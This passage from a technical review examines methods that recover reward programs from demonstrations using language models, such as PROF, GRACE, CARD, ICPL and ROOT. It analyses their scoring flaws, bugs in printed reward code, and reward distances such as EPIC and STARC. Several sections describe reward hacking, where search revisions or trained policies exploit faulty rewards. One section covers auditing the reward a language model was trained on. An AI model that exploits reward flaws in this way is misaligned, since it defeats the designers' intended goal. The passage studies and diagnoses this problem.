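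These experiments therefore provide little evidence about inferring an unknown goal. The text gives much of the answer, and on the running and robot-hand tasks the demonstration is the trajectory with the highest true return in the data set, so the true reward is certain to satisfy PROF's first principle. A real demonstration may not be the best trajectory. If 10% of the trajectories in the data set were clearly better than the demonstration, the true reward would score at most 0.95, and a wrong program with a score of 1 would rank above it.

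### Whether a higher score means a better policy

Sun and colleagues do not report how dominance scores correlate with the results of trained policies. They give results only for the winning program at each stage, so it is unclear whether the losing programs would have done worse. They also do not test the two halves of the score separately.

Their results after each round of revision provide some indirect evidence. A revision replaces the previous winner based on its dominance score. In a count of their results on all 23 data sets, new winners raised average performance 20 times and lowered it 11 times in the first two rounds. In the third round, they raised it three times and lowered it 13 times. Many of these changes are smaller than the variation between training runs, and Sun and colleagues ran the search only once per data set. Still, the pattern suggests that the score can identify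 better programs at first but becomes misleading as the search continues.

Sun and colleagues describe two programs from the third round that scored higher but produced worse policies. One, for the two-legged walker, added a penalty for changes in the height and angle of the torso. Noise in the recorded positions would increase this penalty, which may explain the higher score. The other added random noise to the reward for approaching the goal of a maze. The researchers attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which revisions raise the score without improving the reward.

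The main results use one round of revision on the running tasks and two on the others, the best choice for each group. With three rounds, PROF's total on the running tasks is 700.0, below SEABO's. Someone without the true reward would see the dominance score rise and not know that performance had started to fall.

Good performance doesn't guarantee a correct program either. PROF's prompt for the walker gives the healthy range of torso heights as 0.8 to 1.0, but the simulator allows heights up to 2.0. The winning program copies the error and penalises any height above 1.0. A comment in the same program labels one variable as progress along the track, but the code computes a change in speed. Policies trained on this program reached 82.4 on one data set, compared with 73.8 for policies trained on the true reward, so neither the program's score nor the policies' performance revealed the mistakes.

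### Comparing the available scores

The first cabinet program gives 0.1 per step at the handle and 1 for opening the door. It would do well on a score based on states, because the state with the door open earns the most. Ranking whole trajectories can reveal the program's fault, but only if the data set contains a trajectory that stays at the handle. Staying there for 100 steps earns 10, while a demonstration that spends five steps at the handle and then opens the door earns only 1.5.

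Whole trajectories are also better for judging shaped rewards. A score based on states would probably reject the shaped version of *reach cell 5* because it penalises arrival, even though it gives the walk the same discounted return as the unshaped reward. PROF adds up rewards without discounting, so it would not treat the two as equivalent.

If someone can label trajectories as successes or failures, the demonstrations don't have to be the best trajectories in the data. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) use such labels in CARD, the system described in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*. CARD always trains a policy on the first program and uses the resulting trajectories to test later programs. It trains on a later program only if, for a chosen share of the trajectories, successful ones earn more reward per step than failed ones. CARD requests one program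 per round from the language model, while Eureka requests 16.

CARD uses the average reward per step because successful episodes often end early, and a long failure could collect a higher total. But it also discounts later rewards, which favours short trajectories. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a program that returns 1 on every step gives a 50-step success an average of 0.79 and a 100-step failure an average of 0.63. The program passes because the success scores higher, but a robot trained on it would learn to delay finishing, since the rewards stop when the episode ends.

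Training a policy on each candidate and comparing its behaviour with the demonstrations gives the most informative score, but also takes the most computation. The comparison might use the path of each joint, as Video2Reward does, or the total amount of each relevant feature, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. This would expose the cabinet program's fault even if no earlier recording showed a robot waiting at the handle. A constant or zero reward would also usually fail, since training on it does not steer the policy towards the demonstrated behaviour.

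This score can be low for a good reward if the learning algorithm is poor, and it penalizes a policy that improves on the demonstrator for behaving differently. It also can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the training environment, such as *reach cell 5* and *reach the red tile*.

| Score | Cost per candidate | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating states (GRACE) | Moments | States that show success and states that do not | Rewards that a policy can collect repeatedly without finishing |
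| Expert against other trajectories (PROF) | A few minutes | A full demonstration and worse trajectories | Constants, memorised states and irrelevant penalties |
| Successes against failures (CARD) | Little computation before training | Trajectories with success labels | Features that accompany success by accident |
| Behaviour of a trained policy | One training run | A simulator or robot and a measure of similarity | Rewards that differ only in new situations |

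### Choosing a score

For someone starting with a set of recordings, these steps put the cheap tests before the expensive ones:

1. Set aside some demonstrations before the language model sees any of them, preferably ones from a different starting position or room. With five recordings, FLORA's split of three for fitting and two for testing is reasonable. With only one, keep it out of the prompts and use it just for scoring, as PROF does.

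2. Run a few worthless programs through the score: zero, a positive constant, a negative constant and one that memorises a single state. If any of them does as well as the leading candidate, the score needs fixing before the search begins. For PROF's score, this means basing the tolerance on the spread of returns.

3. Choose the cheap score that suits the data. Separating states works if individual states clearly show success, as in BabyAI. If success depends on the order or duration of events, rank whole trajectories. Use success labels where they exist, and use PROF's comparison only if the demonstrator is probably better than nearly everyone else in the data set.

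4. With a simulator and a small budget, use the cheap score to remove bad candidates and train policies on the best few that reward different things. Compare the resulting behaviour with the held-out demonstrations, and add any failures to the contrast set before searching again. If training is fast enough to run hundreds of times, behaviour can be the main score.

5. Without a simulator, keep the search short. PROF's results favour one or two rounds of revision, and a rising score after that is weak evidence of improvement. Stop earlier if the score on held-out demonstrations falls.

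6. If several different programs have perfect scores, ask the demonstrator for a recording in a situation where the programs recommend different actions.

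## Checking and correcting the recovered reward

A reward program can rank every held-out demonstration correctly and still encode the wrong goal, because the same demonstrations fit many goals. Checking it means working out what the program rewards, watching what a policy trained on it does, and comparing both with what the demonstrator wanted. Working out what the program rewards is far easier with code than with a neural network, but reading the code is not enough. Sapora and colleagues print two complete programs in GRACE's appendix, and both behave differently from what a quick reading suggests.

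### A reward for a hopping robot

One of the programs is a reward for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. Its input is a list of unnamed numbers, which the program calls features. Three lines deal with feature 0, here called `x`. In plain Python, with the comments shortened, they amount to this:

```python
reward += 2.0 * min(0.0, x)     # bonus for negative values
reward -= 2.0 * max(0.0, x)     # penalty for positive values
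reward -= 0.5 * max(0.0, -x)    # penalty for large negative values
```

The first comment is wrong. If `x` is −1, the first line adds −2 and the third subtracts another 0.5, for a total of −2.5. If `x` is +1, the total is −2.0. The program therefore penalises any departure from zero, and it penalises negative values slightly more, although they should earn a bonus according to the comment. Changing the first `+=` to `-=` would give −1 a total of +1.5, which is presumably the intended behaviour. The same mistake occurs for feature 1.

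According to the comments, the expert's values for both features are usually negative, so these lines reduce the reward for the expert's behaviour. The search kept the program anyway, probably because of feature 5. This feature is forward speed in the usual ordering of Hopper's measurements, although Sapora and colleagues never identify it. A value of +1 adds 3 to the reward, which is enough to teach a robot to move forward. Policies trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards came within 5% of the ground-truth result.

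By the same ordering, feature 6 is upward speed, and the program subtracts 1 for each unit of it, so a robot that has to hop loses reward whenever it rises. A hop that moves it forward at 2 and upward at 1 still earns 6 − 1 = 5 from these two terms. The penalty does not necessarily mean that the demonstrator disliked going up. The language model wrote its MuJoCo rewards after comparing statistics of the expert's states with those of other states, and a difference between them may be part of the goal or only a by-product of it.

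### A reward for setting a timer

The other program rewards an agent for setting a timer on a phone. It reads the requested time from the instruction and compares it with the digits on the screen. Having the Timer tab open earns 0.2, digits that match the target from the left earn up to 0.7 more, and an exact match earns 100. The rewards below are for a target of five minutes, which the program stores as the digits 500.

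| Digits entered | Time on the screen | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 seconds | 0.43 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 0.67 |
| 500 | 5 minutes | 100 |
| 5001 | 50 minutes 1 second | 0.90 |

The program ignores any digits beyond the length of the target, so an entry that overshoots by 45 minutes earns more than one that is a single keystroke short. This fault is unlikely to harm the trained policy. An agent that types one digit at a time reaches 500 before 5001, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps, so staying at 0.90 throughout would earn no more than 18. The fault matters more if someone uses the program to rank unsuccessful recordings.

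The function that reads the request has worse faults. It looks for whole numbers followed by "hour", "minute" or "second". If it finds none, it treats the first number as minutes, and if there is no number at all, it assumes 60 seconds. Working through the code by hand gives these targets:

| Request | Time that earns 100 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 90 sec | 90 minutes |
| Half an hour | 1 minute |
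| 1.5 hours | 5 hours |

An agent that correctly sets a half-hour timer gets 0.2, while one that sets a one-minute timer gets 100. The search had only about ten timer recordings, and no score could have revealed the error unless one of them contained a request phrased this way.

According to one accurate and useful comment in this program, the right digits count as success even if the timer has not started. The demonstrator may have wanted that, or may have wanted an alarm in five minutes. Reading the code reveals this ambiguity, which only the demonstrator can resolve.

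Checking readable code requires running it rather than trusting its comments. A simple routine is to delete the comments, choose some inputs, and write down the reward each should get before running the program. For a term that depends on one number, testing a negative value, zero and a positive value is enough to expose the Hopper mistake.

### Goals that GRACE misread

In some of GRACE's failures, the code did what its comments described, but the goal was wrong. On OpenTwoDoors, GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. On SortColors, where the agent has to swap two balls between rooms, some rewards only required it to pick up and drop both balls, wherever they landed.

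The choice of data helps explain these errors. Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each BabyAI demonstration as a success, and that state shows two open doors whichever one the agent opened first. The only clue to the order is the agent's position. The negative examples came from an untrained agent, which probably rarely opened both doors in the wrong order or moved both balls, so these examples did little to rule out the simpler goal.

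Anyone who knows the rules of SortColors would notice that the code never checks the rooms. Someone trying to learn an unknown goal from recordings would have no rules to compare the code with, and would need tests that distinguish between the possible goals.

### Changing the environment

The easiest such test edits recorded states and runs the program on them again. Some edits, such as repainting the corridor walls or setting the phone to French, should not change the reward. The timer program fails the French test because it searches the screen for the English label "Timer" and does not add the 0.2 when that label is missing. Other edits should change the reward. If the screen shows five minutes and the request changes to six, the reward should fall from 100, and in this program it falls to 0.2.

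For the two doors, the right edit shows the agent opening them in reverse order, and for the balls, it shows the agent picking up each ball and putting it back. Both recordings should score lower than the demonstrations, but GRACE's mistaken programs would have given them full reward. The edited states must be possible, since a program's reward for an impossible state reveals little about the goal.

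Training a policy in the changed environment tests more of the program, including states that nobody thought to write down. The programs that Zhou and Li recovered from small mazes also worked for training agents in larger ones. If a policy fails, the reward may be wrong, or the new environment may be harder to learn in. Training another policy there on a reward known to be correct, if one exists, can help show which is the cause.

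### Inference or recall

The three new BabyAI levels that Sapora and colleagues designed did little to show whether GRACE infers rewards or recalls them from public code.

A stricter test keeps the familiar environment but changes the demonstrations so that the usual reward is wrong. For example, the expert could hop backwards, or walk to the blue box on a level named after a red ball, with the instruction removed from the prompt. If the program still rewarded forward speed or the red ball, it would have come from recall or a general expectation about such tasks rather than from the demonstrations. The changed goal should be consistent across recordings so that it does not look like a mistake. GRACE's published experiments do not include this test.

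The printed programs offer some indirect evidence that GRACE did more than recall existing code. The Hopper reward, with its odd penalties on unnamed features, does not look copied from a benchmark. One BabyAI program numbers doors 3 and boxes 8, whereas MiniGrid, which BabyAI is built on, uses 4 and 7. An accurate copy would have used MiniGrid's numbers, although a language model can also recall code imperfectly.

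Another useful control is to run the same method without the demonstrations, because whatever it still gets right cannot be credited to them. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar control for a system that learns from people's preferences. Without any feedback, GPT-4 wrote a cabinet-opening reward whose policy scored 0.9999 out of 1, the same as with feedback. A good reward on that benchmark task is therefore not evidence that a method learned anything from human feedback.

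### Training hard on the reward

A briefly trained policy may look sensible because it has not yet learned to exploit the reward's faults. The first cabinet program, for example, rewards waiting at the handle more than opening the door. Early in training, the robot will sometimes pull the door open by accident, but with more training it learns to wait at the handle instead.

The test is therefore to train for much longer than seems necessary, from several random starting points and preferably also with a second learning algorithm. The program's return is then plotted next to a separate measure of success. If the return keeps rising while the separate measure falls, the program rewards something other than the goal. The trajectories with the highest returns are the ones to watch first.

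The separate measure can't come from the reward program itself. An agent trained on the timer reward could be asked for half an hour, set one minute every time, and still earn a perfect score, and the training curves would look ideal. Watching the screen, or testing the agent on a few requests with answers worked out by hand, would reveal the problem at once.

### Distance from a known reward

Researchers who test a method on a benchmark usually have the ground-truth reward and can compare the recovered one with it directly. Subtracting one from the other is no use, because shaping and scaling change the numbers without changing the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both. Its first step replaces each reward $R$ with a standard form,

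$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random. The added averages cancel any potential-based shaping. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, and the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Rewards that agree perfectly have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71, and opposite ones 1.

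In the corridor, *reach cell 5* and *waste no steps* have an EPIC distance of zero. Giving every cell except the last a potential of −10 changes the *waste no steps* reward from −1 per step to 0 for ordinary steps and 9 for the final one, which is nine times *reach cell 5*. A distance of zero is correct while the corridor has one exit. With a door beside cell 1, the two rewards lead to different behaviour, but the distance rises above zero only if the sample includes steps through the door. The sample should therefore come from the places where someone will use the reward.

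EPIC draws its states independently, so it also evaluates transitions that cannot happen, such as a jump from cell 1 to cell 5. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are inaccurate on these transitions because they fall outside the training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses samples that lack many of the possible transitions, for which the averages may not cancel the shaping completely.

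A small EPIC distance also doesn't guarantee a good policy. The extra reward on the slippery floor averages zero, so it does not affect behaviour there. Suppose we add the same huge multiple of it to *reach cell 5* and to the opposite reward, which penalises arrival. The best policies remain opposites, but the shared term now dominates both rewards. If that term varies 100 times as much as the rest of each reward and is uncorrelated with it, the distance between the two rewards is only 0.01.

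*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC avoids this problem, and describes a family of distances that do. They use the environment's transition probabilities to remove terms that average out, as well as shaping. The version in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) then scales each reward to length 1 and takes half the distance between the two, so the result lies between 0 and 1. If $R_1$ is the true reward, $R_2$ the recovered one, and policy $\pi_2$ does at least as well as $\pi_1$ under $R_2$, then

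$$J(\pi_1; R_1) - J(\pi_2; R_1) \;\le\; U \,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi; R_1) - \min_\pi J(\pi; R_1)\big)\, d(R_1, R_2).$$

The left side is the true return lost by preferring $\pi_2$, and $U$ is a constant for the environment. If $U$ were 10, a distance of 0.01 would limit the loss to a tenth of the gap between the best and worst policies. A lower bound also holds, so a large distance means some choice of policy would lose a lot of true return.

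These distances can show whether a method works on benchmarks, but they can't be used to check a reward recovered from a new demonstrator, because the true reward is unknown. They also ignore shaping that would mislead someone reading the reward code.

### Recovering a training goal that researchers had chosen

Researchers also know the true reward when they choose the one used to train a language model. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments and used it as the reward for training two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. The recovered reward is a linear layer on top of a language model's internal representation, rather than code. It learned to give higher scores to non-toxic text written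 after the training than to toxic text written before it.

In the main results, the smaller model's recovered reward distinguishes toxic sentences from harmless ones with 84.15% accuracy, and the larger model's does so with 88.52% accuracy. The appendix gives separate error rates for toxic and harmless sentences. On a test set with 250 of each, those rates imply accuracies of only 74.6% for the smaller model and 84.6% for the larger one. The paper does not explain why these are lower than the main results.

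Accuracy on human labels does not show whether the method recovered the reward the models were trained on. The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the known one on 72.0% of the test sentences. This is modest, because the smaller model's recovered reward agreed on 64.2% even though it classed every sentence as harmless, after a training run that had failed to reduce toxicity.

In 14.6% of cases, the larger model's recovered reward matched the human label and the known reward did not; the reverse was true in 13.4%. The two rewards were therefore about equally accurate but made different mistakes. An auditor would particularly want to see the known reward's mistakes, because a language model may have learned to exploit them.

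The difference barely showed in the models' behaviour. When Joselowitz and colleagues trained fresh models on the recovered rewards, the smaller model had a 6.15% probability of producing toxic text, compared with 6.71% when trained on the known reward and 12.38% before training on either. For the larger model, the figures were 22.29%, 22.16% and 23.65%. Many different rewards also fitted equally well. Of 60 versions saved during one training run, eight had similarly high accuracy, but some of these strongly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones.

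Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because users can choose the version that suits them. That may be useful for training a new model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to learn what an existing model was trained to do. The experiment also made the inference easier than it would be in an audit, because the researchers had already sorted the outputs into toxic and non-toxic. In a harder test, the outputs would differ in several properties, and the method would have to identify which one was the training goal.

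### Adding counterexamples and asking questions

When a check reveals a fault, the most direct way to correct it is to add a recording that the faulty program scores wrongly. For OpenTwoDoors, this is a trajectory in which the doors open in reverse order, labelled as a failure. Sapora and colleagues call such errors easy to fix, which is true once someone has noticed them.

A correction can break something that used to work. An early version of one BabyAI program gave a reward of 100 when the target was within one cell of the agent or had disappeared from the grid, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. A later version gives 100 only when the target is directly in front of the agent, and 0 when it has disappeared. This suits "go to the red ball". But both versions use only the object and colour from the instruction, not the verb, so under the later one, an agent told to pick up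 the ball would get 0 for doing so. Rerunning all earlier tests after each revision would catch this.

Some faults are better corrected by asking the demonstrator a question than by collecting more recordings. The demonstrator can say in a few seconds whether an unstarted timer counts as success, but recordings in which people always press start can't settle this, however many there are. Good questions are about situations that the remaining candidate programs score differently. If eight programs fit the recordings and each answer eliminates half of those remaining, three questions are enough to identify one. The demonstrator should also be able to answer "it doesn't matter" or "I'm not sure", for the same reason that the language model in L\*LM needed that option.

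### Choosing between videos

Some people can't say what is wrong with a robot's movement but can see which of two movements is better. ICPL uses these judgments to improve the reward. GPT-4 reads a task description and the environment's code and writes six reward programs. A policy is trained on each, and a person watches the six resulting videos and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the programs behind those two videos, a record of how their components changed during training, and a summary of how earlier winners differed, and writes six more. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing the overall winner takes four more, for a total of 49.

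Most experiments used the benchmark's score to make the choices automatically. The table compares these runs with runs in which volunteers made the choices, with 30 programs written without feedback, and with PEBBLE, which learns a neural reward from comparisons alone. Higher scores are better.

| Task | PEBBLE, 15,000 comparisons | No feedback | ICPL, automatic choices | ICPL, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
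| Four-legged Ant | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid running | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow robot hand | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than methods like PEBBLE. Most of that advantage comes from the text and code given to the language model, since the programs written without feedback already beat PEBBLE on all four tasks. The gain from people's choices, which is the difference between the "no feedback" column and the last column, is clear for Ant and the Shadow hand and tiny for the other two tasks. Each figure is also the best of five runs by benchmark score, and users without such a score could not make that selection.

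The jumping experiment shows more clearly what people can contribute. The task was to make a humanoid jump like a real person, and no benchmark score exists for that. Many programs produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer preferred a robot that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. A score based on height would have ranked the two the other way round. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its body before jumping, and 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred this jump to the best result obtained without feedback. Each compared one pair of videos, so the vote shows that this jump was better but is weaker evidence that the method would reliably produce another like it.

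The person waits several hours for training in each round. Some faults also don't show in videos. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows changing commands, because viewers could not tell whether it was obeying them. Choosing between videos is a natural second stage for someone who has already used demonstrations to produce the first programs.

### Treating the program as evidence

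All these corrections need someone to notice a fault or at least to be asked about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, address faults that nobody has noticed. They assume that a designer wrote a reward which works in the environments the designer had in mind, and treat it as evidence about the true reward instead of as the true reward itself. Suppose that rewards are weighted sums of features. If $\tilde w$ are the weights the designer wrote and $\tilde M$ is the environment they had in mind, the probability that the true weights are $w$ is

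$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; P(w)\, \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}.$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average total of each feature when a policy trained on $\tilde w$ acts in $\tilde M$, so $w^\top \tilde\phi$ is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. A larger $\beta$ means a more careful designer.

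For example, suppose a designer chooses a reward that tells a robot to avoid grass over one that ignores grass. If the designer dislikes grass, the resulting walks are worth 8 and 5, respectively. If the designer doesn't mind it, they are worth 8 and 9, because the route across the grass is shorter. With $\beta = 1$, a designer who dislikes grass would write "avoid grass" with probability 0.95, and one who doesn't mind it would do so with probability 0.27. The choice therefore raises the probability that the designer dislikes grass from 0.5 to 0.78.

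Now suppose the map also has a feature for lava, but the designer's environment contained none. Every walk there crosses zero lava cells, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the formula, and the probability of each possible weight stays at its starting value. The written reward may give lava a weight of zero, but this isn't evidence that lava is safe.

The paper's main experiment uses this situation. The designer writes a reward for maps of grass, dirt and a target, and the robot then has to act on maps that also contain lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally will cross the lava whenever that route is shorter. The other robot uses the formula to sample possible true rewards, then chooses the route whose worst result under those rewards is best. Since some of them give lava a very low reward, this robot usually goes around it.

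A robot this cautious may be unable to act in a new kitchen, because it avoids everything unfamiliar. It must also be able to represent lava, or at least detect that something is new. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reduces the uncertainty by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and treating each reward as further evidence about the same goal.

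The idea also applies to reward programs recovered from recordings. If a program leaves out glassware, the demonstrator may not care about glasses, or there may have been no glass near the cabinet in the recordings. With a list of the inputs that never varied in the recordings, the user could see which omissions are not evidence of the demonstrator's preferences, and what to ask about before putting the robot to work.

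### Having a model watch the videos

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia et al., 2026) replaces the person who watches the videos with a video-language model. It starts from a sentence such as "walk forward with a trot gait" and uses no demonstrations. A language model writes a reward program, a policy trains on it, and the video-language model describes how the movement differs from the request. This is meant to catch faults such as a robot dog pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind ones, which earns a high reward for forward speed.

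ROOT's main addition is a tree that permanently records every attempt, including failed ones. Each entry contains the reward code, the trained policy, the intended effect of the change and the observed result. Before the next change, three language-model roles review the tree. One proposes a revision, one criticises it, and one chooses which earlier program to build on. The search can therefore return to a partly successful program when later revisions make things worse.

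On three tasks, the full system's average accuracy, as measured by the simulator, was 51.2%. It fell to 10.7% without the record of earlier attempts, and to 1.9% without the video descriptions as well. The three random seeds repeat only the test of the selected policy, not the search, so luck in a single search could account for some of these differences.

The results also show how wrong a video judge can be. A separate panel of three models rated the final videos from 1 to 5. ROOT's trotting robot scored 4.67 with a measured accuracy of 86.8%. Among competing methods, Language to Rewards scored 4.61 with an accuracy of 9.8%, and LAPP scored 3.94 with 0.0%. The accuracy measure multiplies scores for staying upright, speed, footfall and smoothness, so a robot that trots well at the wrong speed can get a very low total. Even so, the ratings barely separated robots whose measured accuracy differed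 widely. A video judge is safer when used with a direct measurement of the requested property, such as which feet touch the ground together.

Excluding ties, human viewers preferred ROOT's videos to its competitors' in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. The low end of that range is about what chance would produce.

In both ICPL and ROOT, people judged videos and never saw the reward code. GRACE claims that its programs are easy to inspect, but supports this only with program listings and doesn't test it on readers. Whether people can find faults in recovered reward programs therefore seems to be an open question. An experiment could plant faults in some of a set of correct programs, such as a reversed sign or a missing check on which door came first, and count how many faults readers find. Some readers would see misleading comments, some would see no comments, and some would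 be able to run the code. A comparison group would look for the same faults by watching videos of the trained robots.
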